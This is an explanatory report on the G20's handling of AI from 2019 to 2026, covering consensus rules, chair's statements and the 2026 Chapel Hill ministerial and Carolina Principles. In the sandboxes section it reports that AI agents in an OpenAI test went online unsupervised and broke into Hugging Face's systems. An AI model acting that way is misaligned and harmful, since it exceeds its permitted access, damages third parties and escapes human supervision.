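# AI in the G20: how innovation ministerials differ from safety-focused forums

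## What is the G20, and what makes a forum economic or safety-focused?

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum in which 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union discuss the world economy. Five of the countries are in the Americas: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina. The European ones are the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and Russia. China, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia and Australia belong from Asia and the Pacific, and Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and South Africa from the Middle East and Africa. The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as an informal meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and presidents and prime ministers joined in 2008. Its members account for 85% of world output and two-thirds of the world's people, according to *The G20*, by the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA).

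G20 ministers discuss artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a source of growth. Governments have set up other bodies wholly or partly to deal with its dangers, including the summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, the state institutes that test AI models, and a scientific panel at the United Nations. The G20 and these bodies operate under different rules and often involve different officials.

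### How work moves through the G20

The G20 has no charter, founding treaty or permanent secretariat. In a 2025 survey for the *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025) of South Africa's G20 Presidency, 80% of the members that answered thought the level of informality was about right. The member that chairs the G20 for a year, known as the presidency, does much of what a secretariat would do, including proposing the agenda, running the meetings and choosing the guests. Five regional groups take turns to supply the chair, and the previous and next chairs help the current one in a "troika".

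This gives the chair wide discretion. In 2025 South Africa ran a task force on AI and data governance alongside 21 standing working groups, 15 of them overseen by leaders' personal representatives. The United States took over on 1 December 2025 and launched only four working groups at the representatives' first meeting, according to South Asian Herald's *US Hosts First G20 Sherpa Meeting in Washington*. SAIIA lists their subjects as trade, innovation, energy abundance, and growth and deregulation. AI falls under innovation.

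The chair has even used its freedom over invitations to exclude a full member. The United States left South Africa, which still belongs to the G20, out of that first meeting, as the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* records. *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (Kirton, 2026) reports that South Africa was not invited to the finance ministers' August meeting in North Carolina either, while Poland, which is not a member, was.

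The G20 divides its work into two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors lead the finance track. The sherpa track covers nearly everything else and is named after the leaders' representatives, who are called sherpas. In this track, a working group of officials prepares a subject, and the ministers responsible for it often meet at the end of the group's work to issue a text. The sherpas negotiate all year over what should go into the leaders' declaration, which heads of state and government issue at the annual summit. For example, under the G20's terms of reference for its Research and Innovation Working Group (2024), the presidency proposes the group's agenda each year and chairs it, the members adopt results by consensus, and the group reports to ministers, sherpas and leaders.

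Much of what G20 working groups and ministers produce is never endorsed by leaders. The education working group, which dates from 2018, has mostly produced shared principles and collections of good practice, and South Africa's G20 Presidency found that these rarely became commitments that leaders endorsed. When leaders do refer to a ministerial text, "endorse" signals stronger support than "welcome", and "take note of" commits them to almost nothing. Leaders "welcomed" the G20 AI Principles in 2019. Innovation ministers agreed a statement in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, ahead of the leaders' meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

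The two tracks do not coordinate well. In a separate survey of finance-track officials, South Africa's G20 Presidency found that 73% disagreed that the tracks identify and resolve their overlaps. AI is one such overlap. Finance ministers met in Asheville on 31 August and 1 September 2026, and innovation ministers met elsewhere in the state on 1 and 2 September. Both meetings addressed AI, in separate documents of different standing.

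### Consensus, and what happens without it

The G20 decides by consensus, not by vote, which means that no member formally objects. This is a little weaker than everyone agreeing, since a delegation can stay silent and let a sentence it dislikes pass. But any member can also hold up a sentence, and negotiators tend to settle objections by adding qualifiers. The G20's *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) contains many, such as "where appropriate" and "taking into account national circumstances".

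The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and the other leaders adopted a declaration by what South Africa called "sufficient consensus". Gu (2025), in *What the G20 Summit Declaration Means*, argues that this technically met the usual definition of consensus, because an absent member cannot object. The argument is weaker for Argentina, which also declined to endorse the text. Gu, who teaches at Beijing Foreign Studies University, thought the episode could set a precedent, but it had not done so by the following summer. When China alone objected to parts of the finance ministers' text at Asheville, the American hosts issued a different kind of document instead of declaring sufficient consensus.

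That document was a chair's statement, which the presidency issues on its own authority without needing consensus. G20 officials use the terms "chair's statement" and "chair's summary" loosely. An agreed statement, also called a communiqué or a declaration, needs the assent of every member present.

A chair's statement can open with the same words as a communiqué. The U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026) begins with "We, the G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors", and only the title and a footnote show that it is not a communiqué. According to the footnote, all members present agreed to the text except China, which objected to four of its 17 paragraphs. Those four cover supply chains and shipping routes, trade imbalances, the International Monetary Fund's monitoring of imbalances, and debt relief. The passages on AI are in other paragraphs, so every member present accepted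 them even though the document as a whole lacked consensus. In those passages, ministers welcomed the potential of investment in AI and computing to raise productivity, and recognised AI as a general-purpose technology with potentially profound economic effects.

At Asheville, China could use its veto to stop the text from becoming an agreed statement, but it could not stop the United States from keeping and publishing the disputed sentences. Kirton lists the host's insistence on its own wording among the possible causes of the outcome.

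Chair's statements are common in the G20, so another one would be unremarkable. Kirton notes that finance ministers have a long tradition of them, and the G20 Research Group's *Road to the 2026 Miami Summit* (2026) lists another from the trade ministers' meeting in Milwaukee. SAIIA's *G20 Documents* shows that South Africa's AI task force also ended with one in 2025. The innovation ministers' agreed text is therefore notable, whatever one thinks of its content. Some finance officials told South Africa's G20 Presidency that routine use of chair's summaries could erode the finance track's credibility as a consensus forum.

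### Why a text that binds nobody can matter

Neither kind of document creates a legal duty. Agreed G20 texts are soft law, meaning standards of conduct that carry political weight but are not legally binding. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) writes in *What Does the G20 Do?* that implementation depends on each state's political will, but that the agreements can shape global rules and norms.

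G20 texts have had the clearest effect where a body with its own staff took them over. In 2008 G20 leaders adopted an action plan on financial reform, and the next year they established the Financial Stability Board, which promotes financial regulatory reform across countries. In 2014 they endorsed the Common Reporting Standard, under which tax authorities automatically exchange information to catch cross-border evasion. A G20 text can also help prepare an agreement elsewhere. In New Delhi in 2023, leaders agreed to aim to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030, and the same goal appeared in the outcome of that year's UN climate conference. There is less evidence of such effects on AI, though South Africa's G20 Presidency reports that two members credited the 2019 AI Principles with influencing national policy.

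In the survey, only one member in five rated the G20 effective at implementing what it agrees. Three-quarters rated political will highly as a factor that helps implementation, and the same share rated a commitment's fit with national priorities highly. Just 15% gave a high rating to peer pressure, and 10% to formal follow-up mechanisms. Because members were assessing their own forum, the results are more likely to overstate its effectiveness than to understate it. They suggest that a G20 text mostly helps governments do what they were already inclined to do, and gives ministers who favour a policy something to cite at home. Tighter monitoring might change that, but it could also make agreement harder, since some members argued that the G20 reaches consensus precisely because its commitments are not binding.

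### Telling economic and safety-focused forums apart

An economic forum is a meeting whose mandate is growth, trade, investment or jobs. A safety-focused forum is a body that governments created wholly or partly to identify, measure or reduce harm from AI. These labels are descriptive and have no official standing. Four tests help in applying them.

The simplest way to tell an economic forum from a safety-focused one is by its mandate. G20 leaders set out to promote strong, sustainable and balanced growth, later adding "inclusive", and in the 2025 review members wanted the agenda closer to that goal. A state testing institute instead studies what a given AI model can do and how it might cause harm.

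A government sends different people depending on what it thinks a meeting is about. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the US Commerce Department and the White House science office hosted the Chapel Hill meeting. The contact address on the British government's page for the *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) belongs to its business and trade department. A body that tests models would probably involve more engineers, scientists and security officials.

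Economic forums mostly produce principles and commitments. Safety-focused forums may do the same, but some also publish test results or scientific assessments. Consensus matters more for principles, because their weight depends on how many governments endorse them. The accuracy of a test result doesn't depend on who endorses it, though governments may still disagree about which tests to run and what to publish.

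One test of a forum is whether anyone checks that members do what they agreed. In 2014, G20 leaders set a target of cutting the gap between men's and women's labour force participation by 25% by 2025, and the International Labour Organization and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development reported on progress every year. The innovation ministers' statement gives no organisation a comparable job. This test does not really separate economic forums from safety-focused ones, since either kind can have a monitor. It is more useful for judging how much to expect from a forum's agreements.

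Many bodies, including the G20, do both economic and safety work. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board to make financial crises less likely, and 85% of members count that among its most effective initiatives. In 2022 it launched a fund for pandemic preparedness. The G20 can therefore work on risks when its members want it to, despite its economic mandate. At Asheville the finance ministers looked forward to the Board's paper on sound practices for adopting AI. At Chapel Hill the innovation ministers encouraged members to advance "measurement science for AI", which any serious testing depends on. Later hosts of the safety summits that began at Bletchley have also given more room to investment and adoption. The labels "economic" and "safety-focused" describe a body's main focus, which can change from one year to the next.

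### Three terms from AI policy

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same system can write a letter, explain a contract or produce computer code. GPT-4 was a frontier model when the American company OpenAI released it in March 2023 but is far from one now. A rule that names particular models therefore soon goes out of date.

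**Model evaluation** is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it has dangerous abilities. Testers might give a model a copy of a computer network with known weaknesses, ask it to break in, and record how often it succeeds and how much help it needs. The word "evaluate" has a different meaning in the G20 innovation statement, where ministers undertook to assess whether trials of AI in public services bring enough benefit to justify expanding them. A hospital's scheduling assistant could pass that kind of evaluation without anyone checking what else the underlying model can do.

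**Model security** means protecting a model from theft, tampering and misuse, and protecting others from attacks carried out with the model or by it. The clearest example is theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it responds. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't switch the copy off. A model can also be misused without being stolen. The finance ministers at Asheville mentioned one kind of misuse, fraudsters' exploitation of AI, in a paragraph about money laundering.

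## How did the G20's treatment of AI change between 2019 and 2026?

The G20's AI Principles date from June 2019, when its trade and digital economy ministers met together for the first time, in Tsukuba, Japan. The ministers attached the principles to their statement as a non-binding annex (G20, 2019). The wording came from a recommendation that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted the month before, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles*. The annex brought the approach of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, to China, India, Russia and other governments outside the organisation.

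### What ministers agreed in 2019

The annex contains five principles, which apply mainly to "AI actors" (the people and organisations that build or run AI systems), and five recommendations for governments. Ministers wrote that the G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations, a much weaker phrase. Governments therefore backed the duties of developers and operators more firmly than their own, even though their own were undemanding: fund research, encourage data sharing, let developers try out systems in controlled settings, prepare workers for change and cooperate with each other.

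The fourth principle covers "robustness, security and safety". AI systems should function properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, and should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". AI actors should keep track of the data, processes and decisions behind a system, so that someone can later work out why it produced a given result, and should manage risks continuously at every stage of the system's life. The fifth principle, accountability, makes AI actors answerable for ensuring that their systems work properly and for respecting the other principles, in line with their roles and what is technically feasible.

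This covers much of what still worries people about AI, but ministers did not define "unreasonable" or ask anyone to test for it. They also did not distinguish the most capable models from simple tools such as spam filters, which is unsurprising given what AI could do in 2019.

The G20 ministers began the statement's passage on AI by discussing an environment that "promotes innovation and investment", and singled out small firms, for which adopting AI costs disproportionately more. Two paragraphs later, they turned to privacy, security, ethics and labour market disruption.

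### 2020 to 2023: small firms, then the war in Ukraine

Under Saudi Arabia's presidency in 2020, digital ministers supported both halves of the annex, according to the text in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. Each government also committed to advancing the principles, though only "in accordance with national priorities". Ministers noted a list of national policy examples as a first step.

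Italy's G20 presidency focused on business adoption of AI. In Trieste, the G20 (2021) digital ministers observed that few firms used AI and that small firms lagged well behind large ones. Their remedies included access to finance, skilled staff, public contracts and "regulatory sandboxes", which let firms try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed. They also wanted better statistics on AI adoption. They discussed security mostly in terms of protecting companies from cyberattacks and data breaches, which could put small firms off new technology.

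After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the G20 struggled to agree on joint texts on almost any subject. The G20 Research Group lists a chair's summary from the digital ministers' meeting in Bali that September, and an "outcome document and chair's summary" from their meeting in Bengaluru a year later. An official quoted in TimesLIVE's *G20 meeting of finance ministers ends with no communique, absent delegates* (2025) said the reliance on chair's statements began with the war. The form of the 2022 and 2023 texts therefore shows little about whether members disagreed over AI.

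### Brazil and South Africa put inequality first

Brazil restored agreement in 2024, when digital ministers in Maceió and research ministers in Manaus both issued declarations in September. The Maceió text emphasised equitable AI and reducing inequality. TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* (2025) finds that much carried over from the leaders' declaration in Rio de Janeiro that November to the one in Johannesburg a year later, including the idea of AI as a tool for reducing inequality. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees a wider continuity across the presidencies of Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa, which all pushed for greater inclusion of developing countries.

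South Africa went furthest, making "Equitable, Inclusive, Trustworthy and Sustainable" AI one of four priorities for the Digital Economy Working Group and creating a separate AI task force with its own ministerial meeting.

The G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025) includes more on harm than the 2019 or 2021 texts. It covers algorithmic bias, fraud, non-consensual sexual images, disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or sound). It also includes a commitment to encourage evaluation frameworks and auditing tools for "helping to assess real-world performance of AI systems". This is fairly close to model evaluation, but the text mentions it in connection with bias, transparency and human oversight, not dangerous abilities such as hacking.

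The task force focused more on who gets to build and use AI. The G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025) covers data governance, AI in public services, scientific research and datasets in indigenous languages. South Africa and the African Union developed an "AI for Africa" initiative to widen access to computing power, training and data. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, set up a facility to help governments write AI policies. Participation in both is voluntary.

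Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) contrasts South Africa's agenda with a "narrow G20 AI focus" on privacy and security under earlier presidencies. The think tank advised the South African government on the agenda, so it had reason to stress how new it was, and the description does not fit Italy's presidency, which focused mainly on small firms. The paper is right that South Africa considered more of the production chain, from labour in mines to the energy and water that data centres use.

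### Why the 2025 ministerials ended in chair's statements

Digital officials met in Cape Town from 22 to 25 September 2025 to negotiate a ministerial declaration line by line. Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* (2025) gives a first-hand account. The United States did not attend in person but delivered a virtual statement at the start. It disagreed with substantial parts of the draft, saw little value in negotiating every line, and recommended that South Africa issue the text in its own name. The delegations present kept negotiating and all agreed on a text. When ministers met on 29 September, the US representative "effectively vetoed" it, and South Africa issued it as a chair's statement.

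Delegates had already diluted much of the original language on human rights, marginalised communities and the representation of developing countries. South Africa had made concessions to reach a consensus but did not get one, and it had no opportunity to restore the original language. The published list of annexes still contains a bracketed drafting comment from the European Union about a mismatch in the numbering.

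There is less evidence about the AI task force. Farmer's Weekly's *G20 Task Force Three* reports that organisers had planned for it to end in a "high-level ministerial statement". The task force met on 30 September, and Japan's economy ministry (METI) confirms in *G20 Digital Economy Ministers' Meeting and AI Task Force Ministers' Meeting Held* (2025) that both the task force meeting and the digital economy meeting ended in chair's statements. Research ICT Africa blames "key G20 Member States" without naming them.

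Research ICT Africa does not report which passages the Americans disliked. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Washington opposed the presidency's theme, "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability", as contrary to its America First policy. The AI texts fitted that theme closely. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental body of developing countries, praised the task force for taking up those countries' priorities and for echoing a statement on AI by the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia. That alignment probably did not help win American support. None of these accounts suggests that the Americans objected because of testing or safeguards for AI.

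### Johannesburg and Modi's proposed compact

The United States did not attend the leaders' summit in November. The G20 leaders who attended reaffirmed the 2019 principles and named a dozen issues that "must be addressed" if AI is to be safe and trustworthy. The list includes accountability, safety, regulation, human oversight and ethics, but the leaders did not rank the items or say who should deal with each. They recognised a role for the United Nations "alongside other relevant existing fora" and welcomed the AI for Africa initiative. In the finance part of the declaration, they supported using AI in the financial sector while reducing its risks.

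Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, went further and called for a global compact to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. He proposed that its core principles be "effective human oversight, safety-by-design, transparency", together with strict limits on the use of AI in deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He also said that systems affecting human life, safety or public trust should be open to audit, and that people should keep the final responsibility for decisions.

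This was closer to a safety agenda than most of what G20 ministers had written since 2019, but Modi spoke on Sunday 23 November, a day after the leaders had released their declaration. In the same speech he invited G20 members to the AI Impact Summit that India would host in February 2026, part of the series begun at Bletchley Park. Safety was one of several concerns he raised. He also wanted technology platforms to be built on open-source software and workers to move more easily between countries.

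### Four working groups and one innovation ministerial

The United States took the chair a week later and scaled back the G20's structure. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, South Africa's presidency had run more than 20 working groups, three task forces and 13 engagement groups, through which business, unions, researchers and others advise governments. The US presidency has four working groups, and only the one on growth and deregulation belongs to the finance track, according to Palm Oil Magazine's *Back to Basics* (2026).

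In the South African Presidency's 2025 review, many members strongly supported having fewer workstreams and complained of overlapping discussions and administrative burden. But health, food security, employment and anti-corruption, which were among the subjects they most often named as worth keeping, got no working group in 2026. The digital economy, also among those subjects, continued in part under the heading of innovation.

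In 2026 the United States also merged the ministerial meetings into one, the innovation ministerial at Chapel Hill. Research ministers and digital economy ministers had previously met separately, and in 2025 South Africa added a meeting of the AI task force, making three meetings in eight days. Ahn (2026), in a Korean-language report for iNews24, writes that the United States merged the meetings to help research on AI and other emerging technologies lead to industrial innovation and economic growth.

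The US presidency gave the Innovation Working Group a short mandate to look for "shared principles that foster sovereign policy frameworks to promote innovation" in areas including standards, supply chains and skills. The table compares this mandate with the two texts that South Africa issued in Cape Town.

| Subject | South Africa's two texts, 2025 | Innovation Working Group's mandate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
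| Approach to policy | "Risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly" | Principles that promote innovation |
| National control | Jurisdictions may develop, adopt and regulate AI | "Sovereign policy frameworks" |
| Science | Cooperation on computing, datasets and training | Faster scientific and technological progress |
| Investment | Computing, data and talent for Africa; capital for small firms | Manufacturing and supply chains |
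| Skills | Retraining, particularly for young people, women and rural communities | Skilled workforces |
| Standards | Open and international standards, to make AI accessible to all countries | Standards that help innovation |
| The public | Digital literacy, online safety and labels on AI-generated content | Stronger public support for the technologies |
| Harm from AI | Bias, fraud, deepfakes and harm to children; human oversight and auditing | None |
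| Other institutions | UN resolutions, UNESCO, the African Union | None |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the American mandate is only a few sentences long and will leave out more than two long negotiated texts. But South Africa included "equitable", "trustworthy" and "sustainable" in just the title of its AI priority, and the American mandate contains none of those words.

South Africa's 2025 agenda and the United States' 2026 agenda both cover skills, standards and science, and both leave each country to set its own rules. They differ more on investment. South Africa mostly asked who would have access to computing and data, while the United States asked how to get more built. The 2025 texts list reasons why people might distrust AI and some possible remedies. The 2026 mandate makes public support a goal without mentioning what might weaken it, though safer products could be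 one way to win that support.

Some of the older language returned in September, when the G20 ministers at Chapel Hill referred to "secure and trustworthy AI". They also acknowledged the 2019 principles, whereas the leaders at Johannesburg had reaffirmed them. The ministers kept the phrase "sovereign policy frameworks" in the passage introducing the non-binding Carolina Principles.

### Is the G20 an economic forum by nature?

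A State Department statement reported by South Asian Herald presented the new agenda as a return to the G20's "core economic mandate". A fair amount of evidence supports this reading. Ministers put innovation and investment first in 2019, and Italy concentrated on small firms. South Africa, despite its interest in justice, also devoted one of its four digital priorities to small firms and defended AI largely as a means of development. The South African Presidency's review showed that members want the agenda tied to growth. None of the texts from Tsukuba, Trieste, Cape Town or Johannesburg included arrangements to test what frontier models can do.

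However, an economic mandate only loosely limits what the G20 can discuss. The same members thought that health, food security and anti-corruption fitted within it, so they could also discuss the economic damage from an AI-enabled cyberattack. The mandate also can't explain why AI had its own ministerial in 2025 but not in 2026, since members did not rewrite it between those years, although the chair changed.

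So the presidency explains much of the variation from year to year, but its power has limits. South Africa chose its agenda but could not get the digital ministers to agree on the result. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites two unnamed delegates who said that in late June the Americans "pressed to strip the text of language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender" from the draft leaders' declaration. The delegates were plainly unhappy with the American position, and the White House and State Department did not immediately respond. If their account is right, the United States also had to bargain with other members over the text, even though it held the chair and had a firm view of the agenda.

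The influence of the G20 presidency is hard to separate from that of the United States, which blocked the digital text in 2025 and held the presidency in 2026. American preferences also changed over the period. At a 2019 meeting chaired by Japan, during Donald Trump's first term, the United States joined the other members in supporting principles that mention social justice and labour rights.

The chair probably largely decides which economic questions about AI the G20 asks and how much attention harm gets. It is unclear whether the chair could also turn the G20 towards technical safety. South Africa's difficulties are weak evidence that it couldn't, because South Africa was mainly seeking agreement on inclusion and development. Modi's compact would have been a better test if he had proposed it during India's presidency, but he did so two years later.

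## What did ministers agree at Chapel Hill in September 2026?

G20 innovation ministers agreed two non-binding documents, a statement and a set of principles, when they met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. As G20 chair, the United States set the agenda and chose the guests and speakers. The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, hosted the meeting.

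### Who took part

G20 members and guest countries sent both technology and trade ministers, according to Yicai's Chinese-language report *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). China sent its science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, and a vice minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua. Japan sent its trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest, which cites Japan's Kyodo.

In *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, Gökkoyun (2026) reports for the Turkish agency Anadolu that the first day of the meeting covered public-sector use of AI, training for technical workers and policies to encourage innovation. The trade sessions dealt with intellectual property, standards and supply chains. Kratsios led the first day, and Lutnick was the main host on the second. In *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, Curi (2026) describes their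 two offices as competing for influence over American AI policy. A White House spokesperson called this account "fake news".

Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke by video on the first day. Lutnick wanted only guests who would travel. For the second day, Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026) lists Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Alex Karp of the data company Palantir and Tom Brown, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

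Much of their advice favoured light regulation. Musk said that the European Union's technology policy "inhibits progress", as Rozen and Whittington of Reuters report. Zuckerberg asked countries not to restrict open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, told ministers by video that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

Hassabis, however, called on G20 officials to set up safety tests for AI systems. In July he had proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices Wall Street brokers under federal oversight. Ministers did not take up his suggestion in either text they agreed.

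### Did "all 20 countries" agree?

Lutnick said at the closing press conference that "we had all 20 countries agree" (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026), but only 19 of the G20's members are countries, and South Africa was almost certainly absent. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wrote in December 2025 that South Africa would not be invited during the American presidency (IANS, *China backs South Africa after US leaves it out of G20 ministerial*, 2026). South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, regretted that other members had not spoken up for it (Channel Africa, *Minister criticises G20 silence over SA’s exclusion from US meetings*).

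The agreed texts begin "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", so they record only the agreement of those present. China and Russia were among them, and getting them to agree with the United States and the European Union was an achievement, especially as China was objecting to parts of the finance ministers' text that same week. Lutnick said politics had complicated the negotiations, because governments sometimes stay out of a consensus "to make a point". But the agreement does not include the country whose presidency had done the most to add concerns about inequality and bias to the G20's AI texts.

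### The statement and its first two pillars

Ministers agreed on two documents, the Innovation Ministerial Statement and the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). They also announced the G20 AI Prosperity Objectives and the AI Prosperity Compact, which concern workforce training and partnerships with companies. The Carolina Principles are due to go to G20 leaders in Miami for formal adoption, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*.

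The statement has six pillars, which cover policies that promote innovation, the use of AI in public services, technical skills, intellectual property, technical standards, and investment in industry and its supply chains. The first three are subjects for technology ministers and the last three are subjects for trade ministers. This may be why the only passage about AI models themselves comes under standards, a trade subject.

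The first pillar, on policy frameworks, introduces the Carolina Principles. G20 ministers warned that "outdated or inflexible" regulation can unintentionally restrict innovation, and wanted policies to be "well-designed, proportionate, and adaptable". InfoQuest presented this as a warning against excessively strict rules, which is a natural reading, though strict rules can also be up to date and flexible. In the same pillar, ministers said policy should protect "our peoples from risks". They undertook to build their own frameworks "informed by" the Carolina Principles, which obliges governments to consider the principles but hardly to follow them.

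The second pillar, "Technology for Opportunity and Prosperity", is mostly about public services such as healthcare, education, transport and disaster response. Ministers described a sequence that starts with finding promising uses and trying them on a small scale. Officials would choose measures of success suited to each trial, assess the results, and then decide "whether and how" to pay for wider use. Ministers also listed what a government needs before it can expand a successful trial, including good data, secure networks, computing power, suitable procurement rules and trained staff.

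This is sensible administrative advice because a government that followed it would be less likely to spend heavily on a system that doesn't work. But separate measures for each trial make it harder to compare results between countries, and ministers did not propose a common method.

The second pillar offers less to people whom a public system treats wrongly. Ministers mentioned privacy, data protection and "transparent institutional accountability", but not human oversight, which South Africa's 2025 text had included, or a right to challenge a decision. They left the choice of measures open, so a benefits office could measure how many people the system wrongly refused, or it could count its trial as a success based only on faster processing and lower costs.

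### The Carolina Principles, from laboratory to market

The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) has a preamble and 24 short clauses, each in effect beginning with "We aim to". The document never mentions AI, although most of the press coverage was about it. It applies to emerging technologies in general, and Kratsios said governments could use it for "any novel development and within any legal system".

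The reasoning is that governments face similar questions with each new technology. They have to attract investment, make the rules predictable and earn public trust, and they can learn from how earlier technologies fared under past policies. Kratsios told delegates that they "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

Whether that advice suits AI depends on how much AI resembles earlier technologies. Drones and medical devices arrived slowly enough for officials to study them, but a United Nations panel recently warned that AI is developing faster than scientific understanding and government policy, according to Reuters' report on the meeting. Ministers partly allowed for this difference by writing that technologies "may differ in their pace of development" and that governments should apply the principles flexibly.

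The clauses follow a technology through three stages.

**Discovery.** Governments would fund basic research, partly to attract private money, and cut grant paperwork. They would combine public, private and venture capital at every "technology readiness level", a measure of how close an invention is to practical use. They would discuss research priorities with companies and universities. One clause encourages them to preserve and share the results of abandoned projects, which might save other researchers from repeating the same failures.

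The second stage, **commercialisation**, covers the period when an invention works in a laboratory but has few or no customers. Governments would pay for results, as a prize does, where ordinary funding gives too little incentive, and provide places to test products in realistic conditions. They would also buy new technologies for their own use, so that companies have an early market. Ministers also called for clear guidelines for "early adopters", the first organisations to use a product that still needs testing in practice.

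**Adoption.** The third stage is about getting people and firms to use the technology, and it contains most of the advice on regulation. Governments would favour performance-based standards, which set the result a product must achieve and leave the method to its maker. Such a standard might set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic tool. Governments would also promote digital literacy, technical training and secure infrastructure.

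### Sandboxes and faster permits

G20 ministers had already recommended regulatory sandboxes in 2021, but the Carolina Principles go into more detail. A company would be exempt only from "select" provisions, and only where existing law allows it, and "appropriate risk management" would still be required.

Regulators would then use data from these trials to write or revise their rules. This could help people worried about harm as much as people worried about red tape, because regulators often have little evidence about a new product beyond what its maker tells them. Ministers asked for lessons from abandoned research projects to be shared, but they did not ask the same for sandboxes, so regulators in India might learn nothing from a trial that failed in Brazil.

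In another clause, ministers asked governments to consider faster approval for pilot projects, on the grounds that "supervised environments carry lower risk". That is reasonable for a delivery drone over an empty field, but some AI systems are harder to contain. A few weeks before the meeting, OpenAI revealed that agents in one of its tests had gone onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the agents were operating without human supervision, so the incident doesn't contradict the clause, but it suggests that officials should check how good the supervision is before they speed up approval. Ministers gave no standard for judging supervision.

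### Existing rules first, new rules for gaps

Under the first clause on adoption, governments are asked to apply "existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks" to emerging technologies "where appropriate". For example, a medicines agency would oversee AI in medical devices, and a banking supervisor AI that decides who gets a loan. Ministers reasonably argued that these agencies know their fields, already have enforcement powers, and understand what can go wrong in a particular setting.

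The United States describes its own system in much the same way. Klein, an official in Kratsios's office, called American rules largely "sector specific, use-case specific" in remarks that MeriTalk reported. He also thought exports of American technology could encourage allies to regulate similarly.

The clause is about governing the *use* of a technology, which suits a product with one purpose better than a general-purpose model. A hospital, a bank and a criminal may all use the same frontier model. The health and banking regulators would each see part of what it does, but neither has an obvious duty to find out whether it can break into computer networks. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) raises the related objection that the approach burdens agencies poorly equipped to deal with autonomous systems.

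Under the next clause, which could partly answer this, governments should focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address" and avoid duplicating existing protections. Kratsios gave the example of commercial drones, for which governments needed new rules because aviation rules were not designed for large-scale drone deliveries.

A government could likewise argue that no existing agency tests frontier models for dangerous abilities before release, and pass a law requiring such tests. Opponents might reply that laws on computer crime and product liability already cover the resulting harm. Much of the disagreement would be about the word "adequately", since those laws mostly apply after the damage is done. Ministers did not appoint anyone to decide such cases, so each government will decide for itself.

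Existing law also varies between members. Ministers advise "relying on existing legal frameworks where possible", which the European Union can take as support for the AI-specific legislation it already has. A country with no such law might take the same advice as a reason not to pass one.

In another clause, ministers ask governments to update requirements that "are no longer appropriately calibrated" to the technology. In context this sounds like an invitation to relax old rules, but the wording would equally cover a rule that had become too weak as systems became more capable.

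### The cost of waiting

Ministers also asked governments to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they assess regulation. An opportunity cost is the benefit someone gives up by choosing one course over another. For example, if a regulator takes an extra year to approve a tool that detects cancer early, the opportunity cost includes the earlier treatment that patients could have received.

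The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), an American group that campaigns for strong intellectual property rights, specifically praised this point in a letter to Lutnick and Kratsios, welcoming the recognition that policymakers should weigh the "very real costs" of delay as well as potential risks.

There is a good case for the clause on delay, because regulators may be too cautious. People blame them more readily for harm from a product they approved than for harm from the absence of one they delayed. Ministers also made the harm from delay only one consideration "among other factors", and referred to adoption that is "trustworthy, secure, and timely".

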